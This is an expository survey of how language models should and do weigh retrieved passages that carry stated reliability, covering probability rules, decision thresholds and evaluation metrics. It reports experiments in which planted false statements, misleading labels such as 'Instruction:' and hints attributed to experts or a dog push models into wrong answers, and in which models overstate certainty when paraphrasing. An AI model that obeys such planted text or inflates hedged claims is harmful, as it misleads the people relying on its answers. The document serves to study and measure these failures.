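| The passage has a 30% chance of being reliable and is otherwise uninformative | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| The passage has a 30% chance of being reliable and its claim is otherwise false | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Year B has a 30% chance of being right, given everything known | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 30% of the site's pages are reliable, and the rest give one of 20 years at random | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
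| The passage is evidence of strength 30 to 70 for year B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The plain interpolation target is correct for the top row. An unreliable passage in that row is like a page whose date someone filled in without looking it up. The date might still be right by luck, which the prior's 0.10 for year B accounts for.

If an unreliable passage is never right, even by luck, the reader must remove year B from the prior before mixing. The reader then rescales the remaining 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.89 and 0.11 so that they add up to 1, and the mixture gives year A 0.62 and year B 0.30. This assumption suits *ClashEval*, where an altered page is always wrong.

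When the figure already takes everything into account, year B should get 0.30, and the other years should share the remaining 0.70 in their old proportions. These are the same numbers as for a claim that is otherwise false, but the reason is different. Here the plain target counts the prior twice, because whoever set the figure at 30% had already considered how plausible year B was. The extra 0.07 matters little in this example, but the error would matter more if the model's prior and the rating agreed. Suppose a fact-checker with the same background knowledge as the model rates a claim at 90%, and the model's own prior for it is 80%. The plain target would be about 98%, though nobody had evidence for more than 90%.

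Another problem is that a website's score describes the site before anyone has read the passage. Suppose 30% of the site's pages are reliable and the others give one of twenty plausible years at random. A reliable page gives year B only if B is the true year, which has a prior probability of 0.10. An unreliable page gives year B with a probability of 0.05. Year B is therefore twice as likely to appear on a reliable page, and seeing it raises the chance that this page is reliable from 30% to 46%. With $w$ at 0.46, the mixture gives year B a probability of 0.52, and it overtakes year A.

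The opposite can also happen. If year B is a popular mistake that appears on half of all unreliable pages, finding it on this page lowers the chance that the page is reliable to 8%, and the probability of year B is then only 0.17. The law of total probability holds in both cases, but it requires the certainty of this passage after taking its content into account, which is different from a score for the whole site.

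The strangest result is in the bottom row, where a passage that supports year B makes year B less likely than it was from memory. This happens because, under this reading, a figure below 50% means that the evidence points away from the claim. At exactly 50%, the evidence is neutral and year B stays at 0.10, while the interpolation target would raise it to 0.54. The same 50% note could therefore leave a model's answer unchanged or reverse it, depending on which reading the writer meant.

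Munk and colleagues propose taking such statements literally. If a statement gives a probability for something, they use Jeffrey's rule. If it compares how well two possibilities explain the evidence, as in "twice as likely to explain the evidence", they use Pearl's method. The field has no agreed convention, so they offer this as one, and their experiments show that the wrong interpretation can change the results drastically. Under their convention, Jeffrey's rule applies to a note that a passage is "only 30% certain to be reliable", which supports the interpolation target. The note doesn't specify whether an unreliable passage is uninformative or false, so the model's answer has to depend on an assumption about this unless the experimenter specifies it in the prompt.

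### The strength of the evidence

A full Bayesian treatment starts from how likely the passage would be under each possible answer. Odds make this easier to follow. From memory, the odds of year B against year A are 0.10 to 0.80, or 1 to 8. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this passage if year B is right divided by its probability if year A is right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

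$$\log\frac{P(B \mid \text{passage})}{P(A \mid \text{passage})} = \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + \log\frac{P(\text{passage} \mid B)}{P(\text{passage} \mid A)}$$

In the example of the website whose unreliable pages give one of twenty years at random, the probability that a page gives year B is 0.335 if B is right (0.30 from reliable pages and 0.035 by luck) and 0.035 if A is right, a ratio of about 9.6. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes −2.08 and the passage +2.26. Their sum, +0.18, corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1 for year B, which agrees with the table.

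This form works better for several passages. If the author of a second page from the same site worked independently, that page adds another 2.26 and takes the odds for year B to more than 11 to 1. If the second page copied the first, it adds nothing. The interpolation target has no built-in way to distinguish these cases. Applying Jeffrey's rule repeatedly can also give different results depending on the order of the evidence, while Pearl's method gives the same result in any order, as Jacobs points out. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces the difference between the two methods to whether they assume the pieces of evidence are independent.

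The disadvantage is that someone has to supply the likelihoods. For a person writing a note, saying "probably unreliable" is much easier than estimating how often unreliable pages would name a particular year.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply the log-odds form to knowledge conflicts, comparing the possibility that the passage is right with the possibility that the model is right. Their formula combines the prior odds, which depend on how often each source is right in such conflicts, with any evidence that distinguishes the sources in the case at hand. They show that the size of the disagreement can't serve as that evidence, because the probabilities from memory and from the passage are equally far apart whichever source is wrong. Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support this. When the passage was wrong, the average distance between the model's two sets of probabilities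 was 0.375 if its own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, a difference within the margin of error.

Their method also adjusts for the collection that the passages come from. Suppose a program learned to judge answers from data in which a share $\pi_0$ of passages was right, and someone now uses it where the share is $\pi$. The correction to its probability $P$ for the passage's answer is

$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0$$

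where $\text{logit}\,p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the program learned from data in which a quarter of the passages were right and now faces a collection in which three quarters are, the odds increase ninefold. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9. The correction is exact only if the original probabilities were accurate and nothing has changed except the share of correct passages. That share is what the second bridge prompt lacked.

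### When the model has to name one year

A chatbot usually gives one answer to a question like this, and the best choice is the year with the highest probability. If the target probabilities are accurate, a model that always answers year A here will be right 56% of the time. A model that draws its answer at random from the target, giving year A in 56% of replies and year B in 37%, will be right only 45% of the time. So a model's probabilities should move gradually with the certainty of the passage, but its best answer should stay the same until that certainty reaches a threshold, and then switch.

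Under the linear rule, the threshold is the certainty at which the two years are equally probable:

$$w^* = \frac{\text{prior}(A)-\text{prior}(B)}{[\text{prior}(A)-\text{prior}(B)] + [\text{context}(B)-\text{context}(A)]}$$

For the bridge this is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.9898), or about 41%. A model should therefore keep year A for a passage marked as 30% certain and switch to year B for one marked as 45% certain, even though the second passage is still more likely to be unreliable than reliable. The switch comes below 50% because the model's memory is fallible too. At 45%, nearly all of the passage's share goes to year B, while the other 55% is divided between year A and other years.

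The threshold depends on how sure the model was of its own answer. If it had been almost certain of year A, it should keep that answer until the passage's certainty reached nearly 50%. If its prior had been only 0.40 for year A and 0.05 for year B, it should switch at 26%. If a note means that an unreliable claim is false, removing year B from the original prior would raise the threshold from 41% to 47%. The geometric rule would lower it to 18%, which is another result of the veto.

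A model may also be allowed to decline to answer. Pham and Tran score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the best candidate's probability is above one half. This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. In the bridge example, the model should answer year A if the passage's certainty is below about 37%, say that it doesn't know between 37% and 45%, and answer year B above that. If a wrong answer lost nine times as many points as a right one gained, as it might for a question about a drug dose, the best candidate would need a probability of 90%. The model could then never answer year A, and would answer year B only if the passage were about 90% certain.

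Pham and Tran tested these ideas on GRACE, a set of questions they built with correct, incomplete, false and contradictory versions of the same supporting facts. They scored each method by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. With a Qwen model, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct and between −74 and −57 when they were false. The score of any such fixed rule varies linearly with the share of correct passages, so a rule that does well when all the passages are correct can do badly when none are, and vice versa.

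Their system was given the true share of correct passages and used it to decide when to answer. It beat the best fixed method by 26 points when a tenth of the passages were correct and by 21 when half were, but the advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%. Declining to answer when the estimated probability of being right was below one half improved the score at every setting they tried. However, these thresholds work well only if the probabilities are accurate. On *ClashEval*, whose passages differ from the facts the system was trained on, it assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

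## How is context-certainty obedience measured, and how did eight models do?

Obedience error is the gap between a model's output and the output appropriate to the stated certainty. The eight models that Shayegh and colleagues tested struggled to recall their prior answer after reading an uncertain passage, misinterpreted the stated certainty, and trusted complex passages too much. A prompting strategy aimed at these weaknesses reduced obedience error by 25% on average.

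### Measuring the gap

In the bridge example, the target probability for year B at a stated certainty of 30% is 0.37, so a model that gives year B a probability of 0.90 overshoots by 0.53. This subtraction is only an illustration, and a metric can also compare the probabilities of all the answers. Total variation distance, for example, adds up the overshoots across all answers. If the model overshoots only on year B, the total is also 0.53.

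One note isn't enough to show whether a model is obedient, because a model that always puts 0.60 on year B would be close to the target at 50% certainty but far too high at 10%. The table shows the probability that four imaginary models put on year B at five levels of certainty. The last column gives each model's average distance from the target.

| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
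| Target | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Copies the passage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Ignores the passage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ignores the note but hedges | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Always gives the likelier year | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

The hedging model has the smallest average gap of the four, although it ignores the note. The model in the bottom row interprets every note correctly and switches at the right threshold, so it will be correct most often if the notes are accurate, but its average gap is larger. It therefore helps to also measure how much the output changes as the certainty rises. From 10% to 90% certainty, the target for year B rises by 0.71, while the hedging model's output stays the same.

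The bottom row looks bad partly because its scores come from counting replies. A model that always writes the likelier year may still have token probabilities that match the target, and a researcher who can see them would find no gap. Checking token probabilities works less well for models that reason before they answer, because they have usually settled on a year by the time they write it. Repeated sampling still works, but a model that reasons its way to the same sensible choice every time will look disobedient. The researcher could instead ask the model for a probability for each year, if its stated probabilities were a good guide to how it answers.

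### Three ways to miss the target

When a passage is 30% certain, the prior answer makes up 70% of the mixture, and the model has to recall that answer with year B already in the prompt. Suppose reading the passage distorts this recall, so the model behaves as if its prior for year B were 0.50 instead of 0.10. It will then put 0.65 on year B even if it weighs the passage perfectly.

Misreading the note can produce almost the same number. A model that recalls its prior correctly but treats 30% as 60% will put 0.63 on year B. We can't distinguish the two faults at 30% certainty, but we can at 0%, where the model should answer as if there were no passage. A model with distorted recall would still put 0.50 on year B, while one that only misreads intermediate figures would return to 0.10. Distorted recall also matters less as the certainty rises, because the prior counts for less. In this example,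 it adds 0.28 to the probability of year B at 30% certainty but only 0.04 at 90%.

A researcher could isolate the effect of complexity by giving the model two versions of the same claim. One would say only that the bridge opened in year B, and the other would add three paragraphs about the engineer, the cost and the opening ceremony. If both carry the same 30% note, the target is the same, and any extra movement towards year B comes from the added material. Detail can be a sign of careful research, but if whoever set the figure had read the passage, the 30% already accounts for that.

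The effect of complexity is less clear with real search results. According to *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), synthetic data sets exaggerate features that are rare in real retrieved text, which inflates measurements of how much models use a passage. In DRUID, a collection of real retrieved text, individual features of a passage correlated weakly with its use compared with properties related to its source. *ClashEval* starts from real web pages, which avoids part of this problem, but its altered values are still artificial.

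### Reminders, recalibrated figures and simpler passages

The strategy combines prior reminders, certainty recalibration and context simplification. It doesn't change the model's weights, so developers can use it with commercial models.

To give a reminder, the software must know the model's prior answer, which normally means asking the question once without the passage. For the bridge, the software might then tell the model that it had previously answered year A. This reminder leaves out how sure the model was. A model that gave year A in 80 of 100 replies and one that gave it in 40 would get the same reminder, although their answers should differ under the mixture.

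Research on games gives some independent support for reminders. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs lost coherence over extended interactions, even though the prompts were short. It suggests several remedies, including writing a model's internal beliefs into the prompt. But reading those beliefs requires access to the model's internal workings, so most of the paper's experiments used open models.

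Recalibration changes the certainty stated on a passage to correct for how a model misreads it. For example, if a model treats a stated 30% as 60% and a stated 12% as 30%, a developer could write "12%" on a passage that is 30% certain. The developer would need to measure the misreading separately for each model, and probably again after each update.

Simplification would reduce the long bridge passage to its one relevant sentence, but it could also remove a condition the reader needs. If the software shortened the passage about Nebraska's 1998 minimum wage to "Nebraska's minimum wage is $5.15", a model asked about 1997 would have no way to notice that the years differ.

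The three steps combined reduce the error by 25%, and whether that changes an answer depends on the model's starting probability. If the model that gave year B a probability of 0.90 improved by exactly 25%, its error would fall from 0.53 to 0.40, and its probability for year B would fall to 0.77. It would still answer year B in about three out of four replies when the target favors year A. A model that started at 0.50 would drop to about 0.47, which could be enough to make year A the more likely answer.

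Once the software has both the prior answer and the context-based answer, it could also weigh them itself, as Pham and Tran's system does. As they raised the expected share of correct passages from 0.1 to 0.99, the system moved continuously from merging the two answers to following the passages. The exact setting often made little difference. On their mixed set of questions, the Qwen version scored between 43.4 and 45.3 at every setting from 0.1 to 0.5. This approach is easiest when the answer is a year or a name. Combining two paragraphs of medical advice is much harder, so a developer may have to rely on the model to read the note in such cases.

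### A hint from a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how models' answers move when a prompt hints at one, and found a different pattern from the interpolation target, which describes how an answer should move. They gave reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Each hint said that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. A small Qwen model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition" in its reasoning.

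On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{hint}} = \text{logit}\,p_{\text{no hint}} + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the push. A constant push can't match the linear mixture on every question. For example, $\delta = 1.65$ gives the correct result for the bridge at 30% certainty. The table applies the same push to models with other priors for year B.

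| Prior for year B | Linear target at 30% | After a push of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Compared with the target, a model moves too little if it was nearly sure year B was wrong, and too far if it already half believed year B was right. This may not be a mistake, because Bayes' rule calls for a constant push when a hint is always equally informative. A model could therefore score low against the linear target because it treats the passage as evidence of a fixed strength, which is one of the readings of "30% certain" that the note allows.

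But the size of the shift should depend on the source, and a worthless hint should have no effect. The shift persisted when the prompt declared the source inaccurate, and even when it explicitly warned the model not to trust it. These were open models, some with only 2 or 3 billion weights, and a bare hint differs from a retrieved passage, which usually gives some reason to believe its claim. Still, the result makes it less likely that the trouble Shayegh and colleagues found with stated certainty is specific to their questions.

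Guo and colleagues explored one way this pattern could arise. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original probabilities. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward. If agreeing with a hint earns a fixed bonus, this adds a constant to the log-odds of the hinted answer. In controlled experiments with synthetic data, this kind of training changed answers both with and without hints. Two versions of the same model may therefore have different priors, and a fair comparison of their obedience needs a separate target for each.

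### What accuracy and calibration miss

A single accuracy score or context-following rate doesn't account for the stated certainty, and a model can be calibrated overall while ignoring the notes. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Suppose half the passages in a collection carry a 30% note, the other half carry a 90% note, and all the notes are accurate. In cases like the bridge, the passage's answer will be right about 37% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, or 63% overall. A model that gives the passage's answer a 63% probability every time is calibrated across the whole collection, but it is off by about 27 percentage points in each group.

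Poor calibration doesn't prove disobedience either. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* found that models gave confident wrong answers after misleading passages, but those models had no stated certainty to follow. A model that exactly follows a false note about a passage's certainty will be obedient and badly calibrated.

### How the comparison answers affect the score

The target is only as accurate as the prior used to compute it. If a slightly different prompt raised the prior for year B from 0.10 to 0.25, the target at 30% certainty would rise from 0.37 to 0.47. A model that gave year B a probability of 0.60 would then have an error of 0.13 instead of 0.23 for the same answer. The effect is largest for passages with low certainty, where the prior has the most weight.

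Asking a model how sure it is makes obedience harder to measure. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their decisions to follow a conflicting passage. Across all conditions, Claude's confidence had almost no correlation with its decisions, because opposite patterns under two instructions cancelled out. When told to use its own knowledge, it often followed the misleading text with high confidence. Its confidence scores varied more with the wording of the instruction than with what it knew. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* likewise found that a model's internal beliefs can be substantially more accurate than those it states. Repeated sampling or token probabilities are safer for measuring obedience because they measure the model's answers directly.

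A model that ignores every passage can get a perfect score if a researcher takes the context-based answer from the model's own replies. Suppose a model gives year B in 10 of 100 replies when answering on its own, and still in only 10 of 100 when the prompt says that the passage is certainly true. Both ends of the mixture are then 0.10 for year B, and so is the target at every level of certainty, which the model meets by never changing its answer. Setting the context-based answer to year B by hand avoids this problem, but it also counts a simple misreading of a long passage as disobedience. The problem should be rare because most models do follow trusted passages, and checking their answers at 100% certainty would reveal it.

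The measure also needs a rule for replies such as "I don't know". If neither the prior answer nor the context-based answer includes such a reply, the target gives it a probability of zero, and a model that declines to answer a question about a doubtful passage scores worse. In *I Don't Know* (2026), retrieval systems chose "I don't know" more often when their prompts had more instructions about certainty, so these replies may be most common in the tests that use certainty notes.

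The way a study counts hedges and refusals can change its result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), to measure how strongly models' certainty about a fact was linked to whether they followed a passage. V was 0.17 when hedges and refusals counted as resisting the passage and 0.28 when they counted as following it. For Gemini, the link was no longer statistically significant under two of the four ways of counting them. A test of obedience could keep "I don't know" as a separate answer, or leave it out and report how often it occurred.

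### Following a wrong figure

*I Don't Know* computes its certainty score from the similarity between texts, and the scores tend to fall near 0.5. A page about the right bridge can be very similar to the question even if it gives the wrong year. With a score of 0.5, an obedient model would assign 0.54 to that year, although the score doesn't measure whether the page is true.

Giving a system the wrong figure for how many passages are correct can greatly lower its score. When Pham and Tran told their Qwen system that 99% of passages were correct and then gave it false ones, it scored −63.7, about the same as a system that simply answered from the passage (−63.9).

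## Do models act on what they are told about a passage's reliability?

To follow a stated certainty, a model has to detect it, interpret it correctly and adjust its answer to match. Models detect small changes in wording and translate common probability words into numbers much as people do. They fail most clearly at the last step. Several can identify the less trustworthy of two sources but still repeat its claims. Shayegh and colleagues found that the eight models they tested misinterpreted stated certainties, but obedience error measures all three steps together, so most of the evidence on each step comes from other experiments.

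### Nineteen ways to state a false fact

A page may state that a bridge opened in year B, that it might have, or that a local historian believes it did. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how such wordings affect models. They put one false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, before a question and varied the statement along four dimensions.

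| Dimension | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | direct statement, presupposition, supposition, counterfactual, conditional, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Evidence | appeal to authority, report of someone's belief, hearsay | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." |
| Certainty | strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
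| Tone | formal, informal, sarcastic, social media, child-directed, emotional, poetic | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

Du and colleagues made the statements by filling templates with 3,462 facts from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. They worded each fact in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 statements.

Du and colleagues first checked which facts each model got right without the false statement, since a model can only abandon a correct answer if it gives one to begin with. They asked whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and kept the fact for a model only if it answered yes to Paris and no to London. Then they added the false statement and asked both questions again. They counted a model as following the statement if it reversed both answers, and as keeping its prior answer if it reversed neither. The context-following rate leaves out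 mixed results, such as a yes to both cities. Asking two questions guards against models that tend to answer "no" to any question. After dropping two models that got too few facts right in the first check, Du and colleagues analysed 16 from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with about 1 to 30 billion weights.

Averaged across models, six wordings ranked significantly higher for persuasiveness than chance would predict: child-directed and formal tones, commands, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Weak certainty, reports of someone's belief, questions and counterfactuals ranked significantly lower. So models do respond to a "might". But "definitely" didn't make a statement significantly more persuasive, and "I've heard that" didn't make it significantly less so, although most readers would discount hearsay. Child-directed wording such as "Okay sweetie" also made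 statements more persuasive, though it gives no obvious reason to believe them.

Some of these results make sense given what the sentences mean. "Suppose London is the capital of France" invites the model to answer within the supposition, so a model that does so may be correct. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't claim that London is the capital, so a model that rejects that claim has understood the sentence.

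Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones did. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma, with 1 billion weights, followed nearly all of them. (Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to respond to requests.) The instruction-tuned Qwen models followed them often at every size, except when the wording named a source of evidence. Among models of similar size, Llama models usually followed them least often. Instruction tuning generally made models follow them less often, but the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with the false statement about 18% more than the untuned version.

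A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better obedience, since a model may resist "definitely" and "might" equally. Differences between the four dimensions tended to grow with model size in the Gemma and tuned Qwen models, which suggests that larger models are more sensitive to wording. But this comparison averages the strong and weak markers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them grew.

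### The label above the text

Software that builds prompts usually puts a label such as "Reference:" or "Evidence:" above retrieved text. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and Liu, June 2026) tested whether that label matters. The researchers took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Before each question they put a sentence naming one wrong option as the answer, and they changed only the label before that sentence. They measured the share of all 500 questions on which the model chose that wrong option.

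| Model | Correct without the added sentence | Wrong option, "Instruction:" | Wrong option, no label | Wrong option, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

The gap between a model's most and least persuasive labels ranged from 56 points for Llama to 84 for GPT-5.5. "Reference:" raised GPT-5.5's rate to 80.2%, but "Evidence:" left it at 71.6%, about the same as no label. Llama's most persuasive label, at 88.4%, was "Zorple:", a word that Zhu and colleagues made up. So in Llama at least, a label's meaning can't explain all of its effect.

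The low rate for "Example:" is easier to explain, because an example normally illustrates a format or a method and isn't expected to contain the answer to the next question. A model that chooses option B after "Instruction: The answer is (B)" may be treating the sentence as an order. The experiment shows that one word can change how a model uses a sentence, but it is little evidence of how models judge reliability, because these labels describe what the text is for.

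The label still had an effect when the text was shaped like a retrieved passage, but a much smaller one. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong option in 39.4% of cases with "Reference:", 39.2% with "Instruction:", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% with "Example:", a range of about 16 points. The template only stated that a background passage gave a certain option as the answer. A real page would also have a title, surrounding facts and perhaps an author, any of which might further reduce the label's influence.

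The type of task also mattered. GPT-5.5 never adopted a misleading previous solution on arithmetic word problems, which it could solve itself. When Zhu and colleagues removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, the model still adopted the wrong answer 76.0% of the time with the label "Reference:" and 5.2% with "Example:", so the label effect didn't come only from copying a letter.

### Hedges that disappear before the answer

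A model can't act on a hedge that an earlier step has removed. This could happen in a retrieval system where one model summarises long pages and another answers from the summaries. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how models change the certainty of text they rewrite. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase states that the disease is the cause.

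To measure such changes, Belem and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare each original with its rewrite. They labelled the two "Text A" and "Text B", and the model rated which expressed the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It rated each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the pair counted as a tie if it rated the original more certain once and the rewrite more certain once. The paper defines certainty distortion as the share of rewrites rated either more certain or less certain than the original.

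They also collected ratings from 129 people on 240 pairs. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated better with the average human rating than a typical person's (0.47 against 0.34). Any single verdict is therefore doubtful, but the method should be good enough to show which way most rewrites lean.

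Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Averaged over the rewriting tasks, the share of outputs with altered certainty ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49% for Llama 3.3. It reached 75% when a small Gemini 3.1 model rewrote scientific findings in newspaper style. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and they were especially likely to raise it when the original was tentative. Four of the five raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences. Larger models also altered certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

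Paraphrasing the medical texts repeatedly raised the certainty of more sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific texts, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

The test most like a retrieval system used whole documents and included summaries of academic abstracts. In those summaries, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For whole radiology reports, the figure was only 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues hadn't checked their document-level method against human ratings, so they treat these figures as initial evidence.

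An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, along with two other warnings, reduced distortion from 51% to 40% when models paraphrased scientific findings. Increases and decreases in certainty then became about equally common, which removed the overall lean towards certainty, but someone who depends on a particular sentence could still be misled.

The paper doesn't test how a model answers questions from the rewritten text, so any effect on answers is an inference. In the bridge example, suppose a page says the bridge "may" have opened in year B, and an ideal reader takes this as 30% certain. The target probability for year B is then 0.37. If a summary drops the "may" and the answering model takes the claim as 90% certain, the target rises to 0.90. The model could match that target, and so count as obedient, but be far too sure of year B. A certainty score stored separately is safer than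 a hedge inside a sentence, because the software can reattach the score after summarising.

### Reading "unlikely" as a number

If the hedge survives, the model then needs some idea of how much doubt it expresses. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the replies with average human interpretations from 20 earlier studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and mostly gave similar, though slightly higher, numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. People disagree with each other about that word, and their answers cluster near 0 and near 50.

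Errors of this size have a modest effect on the bridge question. Reading "possible" as 51% instead of 37% raises the target for year B by about 0.12. The models' upward shift was on average only about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", a barely significant difference that would move the target by about 0.02. Such errors can't explain why a model would give year B in 95 of 100 replies despite a clear note of doubt.

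However, Petridis and colleagues presented the words in isolation. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) attached them to statements and asked models how certain another person was. Seven of ten models gave humanlike numbers, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. Models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement.

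In a knowledge conflict, the passage makes a claim that the model considers false. If this bias carries over to such conflicts, the model would read "probably" as less certain than the writer meant. Its prior would then count twice, first when it interprets the word and again when it weighs the passage's answer against its own. This would make models favor their own answers too much, so it can't explain why they so often defer to doubtful passages.

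### A source that is right 20% of the time

Stating a source's accuracy as a percentage leaves less room for interpretation. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (September 2026), Ravikiran and Vohra tested four models on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They first recorded which questions each model answered correctly without help. Then they added a sentence saying that a source with a given accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched from its correct answer to that option.

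| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated reliability, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely did. GPT-5.4's apparent robustness when the stated reliability was 90%, the highest of the four models, may be a fault. Without help, the models answered between 43% and 59% of the questions correctly. If a model is right half the time, a source is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only the source will be right on 45% of questions and only the model on 5%, so the model should usually switch when they disagree. If the source is right 20% of the time, only the source will be right on 10% of questions and only the model on 40%, so the model should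 usually keep its answer.

By this standard Gemma did best, while Qwen followed the hint too often at 20% and too rarely at 90%. But the calculation is for an average question, and the right choice also depends on how confident the model was in its own answer. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure that confidence, so they don't describe any of these rates as too much or too little trust. They also didn't report how often a model switched to the same wrong option when an unrelated sentence replaced the hint, so the smallest rates may be noise.

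Other prompts in the same experiment described the source without a number. The models switched in 41.1% of cases overall when the source was "a subject expert", compared with 12.5% when the source was most people who had seen the question. In all four models, the expert had more influence than the source with a 90% record. Claude, for example, switched in 37.0% of cases for the expert and 20.3% for the 90% source. This is a bad sign for obedience to a stated certainty, because a retrieved passage can easily attribute a false claim to an expert, although people may also find "expert" more persuasive than a statistic.

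It isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 and Qwen misread the percentages or read them correctly but didn't use them. GPT-5.4 was one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested on probability words, so it is unlikely to confuse 20% with 90%. Ravikiran and Vohra disabled extended reasoning where they could and asked for single-letter answers, which left the models little room to work out what the number implied.

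### Strong evidence, weak evidence and confidence

A source's quality might affect a model's confidence even if its answer stays the same. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. For each science question, they generated a stronger and a weaker text, both containing the correct answer. One pair contrasted a reputable source with an anonymous online post, and another contrasted recent findings with older ones. Other pairs varied the amount of detail and whether the evidence came from an experiment.

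On a Bayesian view, stronger evidence for an answer should increase confidence in it. The models' stated confidence and the agreement among their sampled answers did rise with the stronger text, but their token probabilities didn't. Accuracy didn't rise consistently either. In the tests that used stated confidence, the models were more confident but less accurate with the reputable source than with the less credible one. For recent findings, confidence and accuracy rose together.

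Kim and colleagues also compared answers given without a text to answers given with several kinds of flawed text, and confidence often departed from the Bayesian expectation. An irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged, but on the science questions it lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Texts from a different field did less damage than texts about other questions in the same field. A text that contradicts the right answer should make a model less sure of that answer, but on arithmetic word problems such texts raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

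That comparison is only loosely Bayesian, because the confidence scores refer to whatever answer the model gave, and a misleading text may change that answer. The model can be highly confident in a new wrong answer and also less confident in its old one. A stricter test would track the probability of the same answer before and after the model reads the text.

A result that is harder to explain away comes from texts that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory, which gives a reader little reason to trust them. GPT-3.5 still used the answers as though the texts were reliable. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% to 85%, nearly the same as with a proper explanation, while its stated confidence stayed at about 84%.

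### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

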